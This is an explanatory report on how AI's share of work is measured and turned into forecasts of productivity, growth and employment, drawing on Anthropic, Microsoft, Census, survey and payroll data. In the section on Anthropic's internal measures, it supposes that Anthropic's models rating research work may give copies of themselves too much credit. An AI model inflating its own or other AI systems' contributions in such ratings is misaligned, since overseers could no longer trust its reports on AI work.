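Even a perfect classifier would record only what happened in the conversation. A bookkeeper might delegate ledger entries to Claude and then spend an hour correcting them, which would count as automation although Claude may have saved no time. If a shopkeeper asked Claude to explain how to file a sales tax return, the conversation would count as augmentation, even if the shopkeeper then stopped paying an accountant to do it. Delegation usefully shows that a user was willing to hand over a task, but it doesn't show that the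 work was good enough or that anybody needed fewer workers.

### Microsoft's study of Copilot

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. For each conversation, a language model identified the work activities the user wanted to carry out and those the AI performed. For example, when someone asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment and the AI's is training a person to use it. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap.

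Recording the user's goal and the AI's action separately is clearer than using a single label. The goal indicates whose work AI helps with, and the action indicates whose work it resembles. In the printing example, AI helps an office worker by doing what an IT trainer might do. Anthropic's index would have to assign the conversation to one task and label it augmentation, so the trainer's part could be missing from the data.

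Tomlinson and colleagues also included some evidence of success. Their "AI applicability score" for each occupation combines how common each activity was with a model's judgment of whether the AI completed the task and how much of the activity it could cover. They reported users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings separately, as a measure of satisfaction. A thumbs-up is weak evidence of success, because a user can like an answer that turns out to be wrong. The researchers warned against concluding that jobs will disappear where AI performs the activities and grow where it assists with them, because they had no data on how businesses responded.

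Interpreters and translators ranked first in Microsoft's study, while computer programmers rank first in Anthropic's. The difference probably reflects who uses each product more than what AI can do. Microsoft's Copilot was a general chatbot attached to a search engine, while Anthropic's Claude is especially popular with programmers. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, similar to their share of Claude use, but they are 4 percent of US workers. Women made up 12 percent of respondents. No single company's records can show how much AI a whole occupation uses, because an accountant who uses Copilot but not Claude is missing from Anthropic's data.

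### Observed exposure

Conversation counts are also a poor measure of how much working time people spend on a task. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported on Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 sessions involving research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of all sessions and 48.1 percent of those in Claude Code, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6 percent of their time on it.

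Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, deal with this by weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them. Their measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's task time spent on tasks for which people make significant work-related use of Claude, with assistive use counted at half. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Keep the tasks that the 2023 exposure ratings classed as feasible for a language model, with or without added software.
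2. Count a task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use.
3. Give automated use full weight and augmented use half weight.
4. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

A bookkeeper might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI automates, 8 hours on tasks it assists with, and the other 22 on tasks for which there is little or no recorded use. Observed exposure is then:

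(10 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 40 = 14 ÷ 40 = 0.35

The half weight is a judgment call. The result would be 0.25 if assisted hours had no weight and 0.45 if they had full weight. A job with 14 automated hours and no assisted ones would also score 0.35, as would one with 28 assisted hours and no automated ones, but the worker in the first job has much more reason to worry. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternative rules and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. That supports using the measure to rank occupations by exposure, but not to establish any particular level of exposure, since a change of rule can move every occupation up or down together.

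The threshold in the second step matters even more for interpreting the score. Once enough people use Claude for ledger entries, all the time bookkeepers spend on ledger entries counts as covered, even for bookkeepers who have never used AI. A score of 0.35 therefore means that AI use has reached tasks that take up roughly 35 percent of the job, after the discount for assistance, not that AI does 35 percent of the work.

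A low score can mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in its November 2025 sample of chats, but the ten most common accounted for 24 percent of the chats. The others averaged about one chat in 4,000 each, so the threshold probably excludes many tasks that people use Claude for.

| Group | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 |
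| Computer and mathematical occupations | 0.33 |
| All cognitive occupations | 0.22 |
| All other occupations | 0.01 |
| All workers | 0.14 |

The average score is 0.22 for cognitive occupations and 0.01 for all others. Cognitive occupations here are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of US workers, so the overall average is 0.624 × 0.22 + 0.376 × 0.01 = 0.14. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations that score zero. The averages come from Anthropic's later paper on economic scenarios, which uses them as the starting point for its forecasts and calls them conservative. Tasks for which AI is rarely used count as zero, and the data are from late 2025.

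The gap between use and rated exposure is large even where AI is most popular. Computer and mathematical occupations score 0.33 for use but 0.94 on the 2023 ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest legal constraints, missing software, the need for human checks, and tasks that models can't yet do well as possible reasons. The measure can't separate these causes, even though a better model could do those tasks well within months and a legal constraint might last for decades.

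Some independent evidence suggests that observed exposure is relevant to employment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. But the link is slight, and it is with a forecast that could be wrong for the same reasons as the exposure measure.

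Respondents to Anthropic's survey estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and their estimates were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. This is to be expected, since the question was about what AI *could* do and most respondents were keen users. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work, and often said that AI lacks judgment and an understanding of context. They may know more about what the job requires, or their jobs may be different.

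### Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys can reach people who use other AI products or none. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. In late 2025, 18 percent said yes. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. In 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. This is higher than the 18 percent of firms that reported using AI, which suggests that some managers don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as the firm using AI.

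The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), the Census Bureau changed how it asks about AI, which sharply raised the share of firms reporting current or expected use. A forecast that "30 percent of US firms will use AI by 2027" therefore needs to specify the version of the question, and answers from before and after the change should not be treated as a single trend.

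The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey workers about their use of AI. In August 2025, about 37 percent of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but this use took up only 5.7 percent of all working hours, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. The average user therefore spent about 15 percent of the work week using it, or six hours out of 40. The Forecasting Research Institute based its question about working hours on this study. Hours are a much better basis for a forecast about employment than the number of users, although these figures measure time spent using AI rather than time saved by it.

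The share of firms using AI overstates the share of work done with it because each firm that says yes may use it very little. If firms with 32 percent of all workers use AI, half of those workers use it themselves, it suits a quarter of their tasks, and they turn to it on half the occasions when those tasks come up, then AI is involved in:

0.32 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2 percent of the work

Only the first of those four numbers comes from the Census Bureau, and the others are illustrative. Anthropic's economists made a similar adjustment. They assumed that in mid-2026 people used AI in 10 percent of the instances of tasks it had reached. Multiplying that by the average observed exposure of 0.14 gives AI a 1.4 percent share of US work.

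Bick et al.'s figure is four times as high, even though it is a year older. Part of the gap comes from the half weight for assistance and from tasks below the threshold. Workers may also report a whole hour of AI use when they consulted a chatbot for only ten minutes of it. Anthropic's economists also chose the 10 percent based on the firm surveys rather than measuring it. The workers' survey is probably the better guide to how much time people spend with AI, because its respondents reported that time directly. By either estimate, the share of work involving AI was in single digits when almost a fifth of firms and more than a third of workers were already using it.

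### Measures inside Anthropic

Some of the highest figures for AI use at work are from inside AI companies. Anthropic has published at least three figures for its own AI use in August and September 2026, and they differ widely.

| Measure | What it counts | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, September | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Anthropic, from its own count | Over 90% |
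| Agent hours, August | Hours worked by interactive AI agents, compared with employees' hours | Anthropic's researchers | 6 to 1, or 86% of the total |
| Research and development, August | AI research and development work that Claude led, under human supervision | Anthropic's own models | 26% |

The first figure comes from an October securities filing and depends on what the company counts as a contribution and as Claude's writing. Press reports also differ. In mid-2026, when Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, The Next Web titled its article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder reported more than 90 percent.

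The share of code that Claude writes also differs from the share of engineers' work that it does. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 percent of the week writing code and the rest designing, reviewing and testing. If Claude does 90 percent of the coding and everything else takes as long as before, the same output now takes 60 + 4 = 64 percent of the week. The engineer can then produce 1.56 times as much, rather than the ten times as much that would be possible if Claude did 90 percent of all the work. If checking Claude's code takes another 16 percent of the week, the engineer can produce only 1.25 times as much. The Next Web reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

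A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, includes a similar guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, partly because people would use it to produce a lot of very low-value code. That guess may be too low for the agents of late 2026, which also test and debug, but the reasoning still explains why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity.

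The agent hours come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted agents. But an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. It could contain a week's worth of human work or only failed attempts, and somebody has to look at the result to find out. Even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. An increase in agent hours may therefore mean either more useful work or more output that nobody has read.

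The 26 percent figure is the most relevant of the three for forecasts of AI research, because it concerns who leads the work and covers more than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three public measures, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent six months later.

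That rise could make the underlying change look more abrupt than it was. If AI did 45 percent of every project in February and 55 percent in August, and a project counted as led by AI when AI did more than half of it, the share of projects led by AI would jump from zero to 100 percent, although AI's contribution grew by only ten percentage points. Anthropic's projects are much more varied than that, but any measure with a cut-off has this tendency. Publishing the full distribution of ratings would show how much of the rise came from projects close to the cut-off.

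Models are the only practical way to rate so much work, but Anthropic's own models may give other copies of themselves too much credit, or miss how much a researcher had decided before the first prompt. New raters could also change the figure even if the work stayed the same, as happened when newer models applied the 2023 exposure rubric. Having people rate a random sample of the same projects, without seeing the models' ratings, would show how far to trust the models. Anthropic has asked staff about their work before, surveying 132 engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 for a study in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

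A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog objects that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how having AI changes what work a company does, a problem that better ratings wouldn't solve. A team that used to run ten experiments a month might now run the same ten and have Claude run another ten that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share of the experiments is 50 percent, but it has replaced none of the team's work. The extra experiments may still be valuable, so they belong in a forecast of research progress, but not in a forecast of how many researchers the company needs.

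Outsiders can't yet settle these questions. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and METR has already completed one investigation with a high level of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

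## Turning task measures into forecasts of growth and employment

A forecaster who knows how much work AI does still has to estimate the effect on output and jobs. The usual method multiplies four numbers. Economists have used versions of it in three well-known forecasts since 2024, and their estimates range from 0.07 to 2.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

### The productivity formula

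Suppose a country produces $1,000 of output and pays $600 of that to workers. The tasks that AI affects account for 20 percent of wages, or $120. People use AI for half of that work, worth $60, and it makes the work 10 percent cheaper. The country can now produce the same output for $6 less, so TFP rises by about 0.6 percent. In symbols:

TFP gain ≈ s × m × d × a = 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.006

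Here, s is the labour share, m is the share of tasks that AI affects (weighted by wages), d is the share of those tasks' instances that people do with AI, and a is the saving on each instance. An instance is one performance of a task, such as running one client's payroll for May. Exposure ratings and tests of AI help estimate m, records of use help estimate d, and experiments with workers help estimate a.

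The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of one item raises an efficient economy's productivity in proportion to that item's share of total spending. Larger cost reductions change what people buy, so the formula becomes less accurate as AI's effects grow.

It also gives a one-off gain. If AI raises TFP by 6 percent over ten years, annual growth is about 0.6 percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its old rate, unless AI spreads further or keeps improving. The gain becomes extra output only if the workers freed by AI produce something else.

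### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

In April 2024, Daron Acemoglu used the formula to forecast that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US TFP growth for ten years. Two months later, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used different inputs in *AI and Growth* and got 0.68 points. The comparison below comes from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool where readers can try their own inputs.

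| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those for which AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **About 10** |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all point the same way, and the formula multiplies them.

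Acemoglu's exposure estimate of 20 percent matches the one by Eloundou and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rated the abilities a job needs instead of its tasks and estimated exposure in the United States at about 60 percent. Ratings can't settle this disagreement, because three newer AI models differed by even more when they applied the same rubric to the same tasks.

Both forecasts based the share of tasks worth doing with AI on a study of computer vision. It found that, at the prices of the time, US firms would save money by using AI for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could help with. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent within ten years. A fall of 50 percent a year would raise it to about 80 percent. Their approach is better, since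 computing was clearly going to get cheaper, but both forecasts apply a result about recognising images to AI that mostly handles text.

The savings estimates come from experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer service agents to get 27 percent. The agents gained 14 percent in their first month with AI and about 25 percent after three months. Aghion and Bunel used the 25 percent figure and added a study of programmers, who gained 56 percent, for an average of 40 percent. Acemoglu had left the programmers out because their task was too narrowly defined.

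Acemoglu's inputs imply that people will do 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks with AI after ten years (0.20 × 0.23). By August 2025, US workers reported using generative AI for 5.7 percent of their working hours. Some of that use may save nothing, and hours are not the same as tasks weighted by their value. But AI use seems very unlikely to be lower in 2034 than in 2025, so Acemoglu's adoption figure looks too low. The TFP forecast could still be right if the savings are small.

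Aghion and Bunel also set every input to the lowest and then the highest value they found credible, which gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. As a check, they looked at earlier technologies and found that productivity growth rose by 0.8 points a year during the US computer boom and by 1.3 points when European factories adopted electricity. Other methods have produced higher figures. Cunningham (2025) lists published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, including one of 2.5 percent from the Bank for International Settlements that appeared between Acemoglu's paper and Aghion and Bunel's.

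### The Anthropic Institute's model

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, starts from the same formula and adds a labour market. It divides workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs), whose tasks AI can affect, and everyone else. It presents three scenarios for the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities, and uses five inputs to describe AI in each.

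| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of their instances done with AI (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Saving per instance, in logs (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | Same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New human tasks per automated task | Same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

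The 2026 value of m is average observed exposure, and the value of d is the economists' rough adjustment of the Census Bureau's survey of firms. The savings are based on field trials and results at firms that use AI heavily. They are about a quarter of the gain Anthropic's researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude.

An automation share of 0.5 is close to the share Anthropic observed in chats in 2025. The modest scenario's figure for new tasks comes from research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that between 1987 and 2017, new tasks appeared about half as fast as machines took over old ones. In the four decades before that, new tasks had roughly kept pace.

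All the 2030 values are assumptions. The economists took their values for m from the low end, the middle and near the high end of the 2023 exposure ratings. The three scenarios also start from different present-day savings and automation shares, so good measurements of either in 2026 would already be evidence for one scenario over another.

In the substantial scenario, AI does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030. The formula then gives:

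TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is therefore about 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The 0.45 is a fall in the logarithm of the cost, so each instance costs 36 percent less, and the same money buys 57 percent more work. For a fall this large, the formula slightly overstates the gain, and the model's exact equation gives 0.029.

The model assumes that m and d follow S-shaped curves between 2026 and 2030, so a forecaster can calculate intermediate values. AI's share of US work starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. At the start of 2028, it would be about 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial scenario and 7.5 percent in the extreme scenario.

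According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs. The choice of measure could also mislead people, since someone who compared these curves with the survey of workers' hours would conclude that the United States had passed the substantial scenario's 2028 level in 2025.

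### Who gains and who has to move

The formula doesn't include the automation share, because a given saving raises productivity equally whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. But the difference is large for the worker. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $100 for a task and AI can do it for $95. The economy gains $5, but the bookkeeper loses $100, and $95 goes to the owners of the software and computers instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, because it displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly.

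To first order, workers and owners of capital divide the productivity gain between them:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of using capital = TFP gain

Automation needs a lot of computers and data centres, and the model assumes that investors will supply them only for a better return. In the substantial scenario, this raises the price of using capital by 4.6 percent and leaves wages 1.9 percent higher than without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, its price would not rise, and the wage gain would be 5.5 percent.

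Growiec and colleagues expect this effect to become extreme once AI can do every essential task. Physical capital such as chips and robots would then limit growth, and its share of income would rise towards 100 percent. Few people own much capital. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stocks, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything.

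The number of people who have to leave cognitive work depends mostly on the two inputs that have no effect on TFP in the formula. For the substantial scenario, employment outside cognitive work has to rise by roughly:

| Source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks, less new ones | (1 − 0.25) × 0.75 × 0.12 | 6.8% |
| Time saved on augmented tasks | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.45 | 0.7% |
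| **Total** | | **7.4%** |

The 0.5 reflects the model's assumption that customers use about half of each saving to buy more of the same work. The cognitive group is 1.66 times as large as the other, so the same number of people is 4.5 percent of it. The figure would be 1.6 percent if AI only helped workers, and 7.2 percent if it always replaced them and created no new tasks. TFP would rise by 3 percent in all three cases, so a good forecast of productivity is of little use for predicting the number of cognitive jobs.

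#### Job search and slow wages

Displaced workers don't move into other occupations immediately. In normal times, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive work. The share is 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals. To represent this difficulty, the model makes a job search outside a worker's own group 0.17 times as effective as one inside it, both in normal times and in the modest scenario. The economists lower this to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one, on the grounds that a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, especially when many others are also trying to switch.

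How quickly wages adjust matters just as much. If employers could cut cognitive workers' pay at once, they would have little reason to dismiss anyone. The standard version of the model assumes that, within one year, pay closes half the gap to the level at which everyone would have work. The table shows how the extreme scenario changes with the speed of adjustment.

| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
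|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half the gap in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Half the gap in seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The AI is the same in all three rows. With flexible pay, unemployment is below the model's normal level of 3.8 percent, but cognitive workers lose two fifths of their pay. A definition of transformative AI based on a level of unemployment would be met in only two of the three cases.

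### Three versions of 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all work | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth, past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth, past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
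| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher than without AI, but TFP is only 3.1 percent higher. Most of the difference comes from the capital stock, which is 13.8 percent larger. If AI leads to a lot of investment, a threshold for output growth is therefore easier to reach than one for TFP growth.

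Without AI, TFP in the model grows by 1 percent a year. If that is taken as the historical average, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, which is three to five times that average, would be 3 to 5 percent. Growth in the substantial scenario is below this, at 2.3 percent, even though Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, says that AI in this scenario would have a bigger impact than the internet or the railroad. Only the extreme scenario meets the threshold. With the Forecasting Research Institute's higher post-war average, the threshold is 6 to 10 percent, and the extreme scenario reaches only the lower part of that range.

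The 7.3 percent is also growth for a single year. MIT Stone Center calculates that the extreme scenario adds an average of 2.1 points a year to TFP growth over the six years to 2030. Including the 1 percent that would have happened anyway, the average is about 3.1 percent, just over three times the usual rate. The model stops in 2030, so it can't show whether growth would stay high. A forecaster who uses this threshold should say how many years the growth has to last.

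In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay is 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. The economists calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and would still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

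### How eight tasks became one input

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional:

1. write everyday emails and documents for a business;
2. keep a small firm's books each month;
3. complete a person's tax return accurately;
4. draft and negotiate a routine contract;
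5. create a working software product and keep it running;
6. carry out a scientific study and get it published;
7. make a profit from a small online shop or service that has no human staff;
8. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The economists counted how many tasks each person expected AI to do by 2030. They treated all eight as 95 percent of cognitive work, to allow for work that people will still do in person, and multiplied by the cognitive group's share of employment. The median respondent expected six tasks, so:

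m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44

Answers to other questions supplied the values for adoption, the automation share, the saving and how long displaced workers would take to find a new kind of job. The economists then ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment is 4.6 percent, almost exactly as in the substantial scenario.

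That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents didn't forecast GDP or unemployment. They expected AI to be more capable than in the substantial scenario but to automate less, and these differences partly cancel out. The economists also used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey left out, including the number of new tasks and the supply of capital.

Counting tasks is the weakest step. Each task adds about 12 percent of cognitive work, so someone who expects a Nobel-winning AI raises m as much as someone who expects AI to write routine emails, although far more jobs involve writing emails. The survey also asked employed people how much of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, whereas the list of tasks gives 71 percent. Using 27 percent gives an m of 0.17, below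 the modest scenario's value. With the public's median answers for adoption and savings, this lowers the formula's TFP gain from 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

Both answers may be biased. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI can learn to do, or they may know about difficulties that a short description of someone else's work leaves out.

The question about savings has a simpler flaw because it asked how long a suitable task takes with today's AI, and the economists used the answer as the saving in 2030. Respondents who expect AI to get much better at its work by then could not say so. About 30 percent of respondents reported no saving at all, while 49 percent said AI cuts the time at least in half.

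### Objections from both sides

People who expect rapid change can object that the model omits physical work. In the model, AI has no effect on the 38 percent of workers outside cognitive occupations, which is the main reason the economists stop at 2030. Capable robots would raise growth, but they would also take away the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into, so the extreme scenario's 34 percent pay rise for electricians and nurses' aides might not happen.

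AI also has very little influence on research in the model. Research spending follows a fixed path as a share of GDP, so AI speeds up discovery mainly by making the economy larger. A GDP gain of 5 percent would raise yearly TFP growth only from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030.

The model has no mechanism for AI research to improve AI. Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the economists had to represent that improvement by manually raising m or a. More than one economist who reviewed a draft thought that it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Aghion and Bunel's forecast leaves out the same effect.

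Some reviewers reasonably doubted that the occupations AI affects will shrink. Whether they do depends on how customers respond to lower prices. The model represents this response by assuming that tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. At that value, work that AI helps people do more cheaply needs fewer human hours, but at any value above one it would need more. Published estimates fall on both sides of one.

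The same 0.5 applies between an AI's review of a contract and a person's review, as if they were different products, though most clients would probably treat two good reviews as interchangeable.

The assumed supply of capital also has large effects. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If investors were only a third as responsive to higher returns, the wage would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, and if they were perfectly responsive, it would be 30 percent higher. The economists assumed more responsiveness than five years of saving at historical rates would support, because companies can finance data centres worldwide and build them in a year or two. That is reasonable for data centres, but shortages of power or chips could prove it wrong.

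Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation advances gradually, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when their costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Anthropic's model instead counts the full saving as soon as an instance is automated. That would be right if AI had become much cheaper than workers before firms adopted it, which fits slow adoption, but it would overstate early gains if firms switched promptly.

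Some of the model's omissions could change the results in either direction. It leaves out the spending boom from building data centres, which would raise growth for a time, and the further job losses caused when dismissed workers cut their spending. Reviewers also disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme one was only a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

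### Why economists forecast less growth

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected US growth of 3.3 percent a year by 2030 if AI progress was rapid. AI experts expected 3.7 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The AI in the rapid scenario can run a company and do housework, so it is at least as capable as the AI in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where growth is 15.4 percent.

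Much of that gap comes from the different periods covered. The 15.4 percent covers only the last year before 2030, when the economy is growing fastest, while the survey asked about average growth from the start of 2025. Over those five years, growth averages about 3.6 percent in Anthropic's substantial scenario and 7.6 percent in its extreme one. The surveyed economists' growth forecast was close to the substantial scenario, but they expected higher unemployment, at 6 percent compared with the model's 4.6 percent.

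The formula can also show what their forecasts imply. They expected TFP growth of 2.0 percent a year under rapid progress, one point above its recent rate, which adds up to 0.05 over five years. With the extreme scenario's saving of 0.8 per instance, AI's share of all work would have to be:

0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.10

That is a third of its share in the extreme scenario, which makes sense if AI becomes extremely capable only near the end of 2030 and firms have little time to adopt it.

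Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for the 2050 forecasts, because firms would have had two more decades to adopt AI. The economists forecast 3.5 percent growth in output and 2.5 percent growth in TFP for that year. Such output growth is far from explosive, but the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that it would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would.

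Economists could hold that view without doubting AI's abilities. Suppose TFP growth stays 1.5 points above its recent rate for 25 years, which adds up to 0.375. The formula gives almost the same result if AI does *all* cognitive work and gets 2.7 times as much done for each dollar, a saving of 1.0 in logs:

0.6 × 0.62 × 1 × 1.0 = 0.37

So even complete automation of office work, spread over 25 years, would produce growth that looks fairly ordinary. Much faster growth would require AI to keep getting cheaper at the same work, take over physical work or speed up research. Someone who forecasts 3.5 percent may doubt that AI will do any of these, or may expect firms to use it for fewer tasks. Asking economists for their values of m, d and a, as Anthropic asked the public, would show which reason explains their forecasts.

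## Checking the forecasts against employment data

Dario Amodei has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists have enough employment data to start checking forecasts like this one. They can't observe what would have happened without AI, so most compare workers in jobs exposed to AI with workers in jobs that aren't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

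Suppose employment of young bookkeepers falls by 6 percent after 2022, while employment of young roofers rises by 4 percent. This 10-point difference measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A 2026 Brookings review lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other possible explanations for such a difference. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before 2022 and compare occupations that are otherwise similar, but they cannot rule out causes that nobody measured.

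### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 revision follows between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that ADP observed continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure ratings.

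Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall for exposed young workers is therefore:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19 percent

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, compared with 6 percent overall, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. The shortfall among younger workers was 15 percent in July 2025, by the same measure that later gave 19 percent. The study's first version reported 13 percent for that month, but it adjusted for events at each firm, so comparing 13 with 19 exaggerates the deterioration.

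The gap exists because firms are hiring fewer exposed young workers. Those already employed have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The decline is steepest in occupations where people use Claude mostly for automation, and young workers show no similar decline in occupations where people use it mostly to augment their work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

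The next table shows how far employment growth for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that ADP has observed since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
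| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education halves the gap from 18 points to 9, and economists can reasonably disagree about which figure better estimates AI's effect. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

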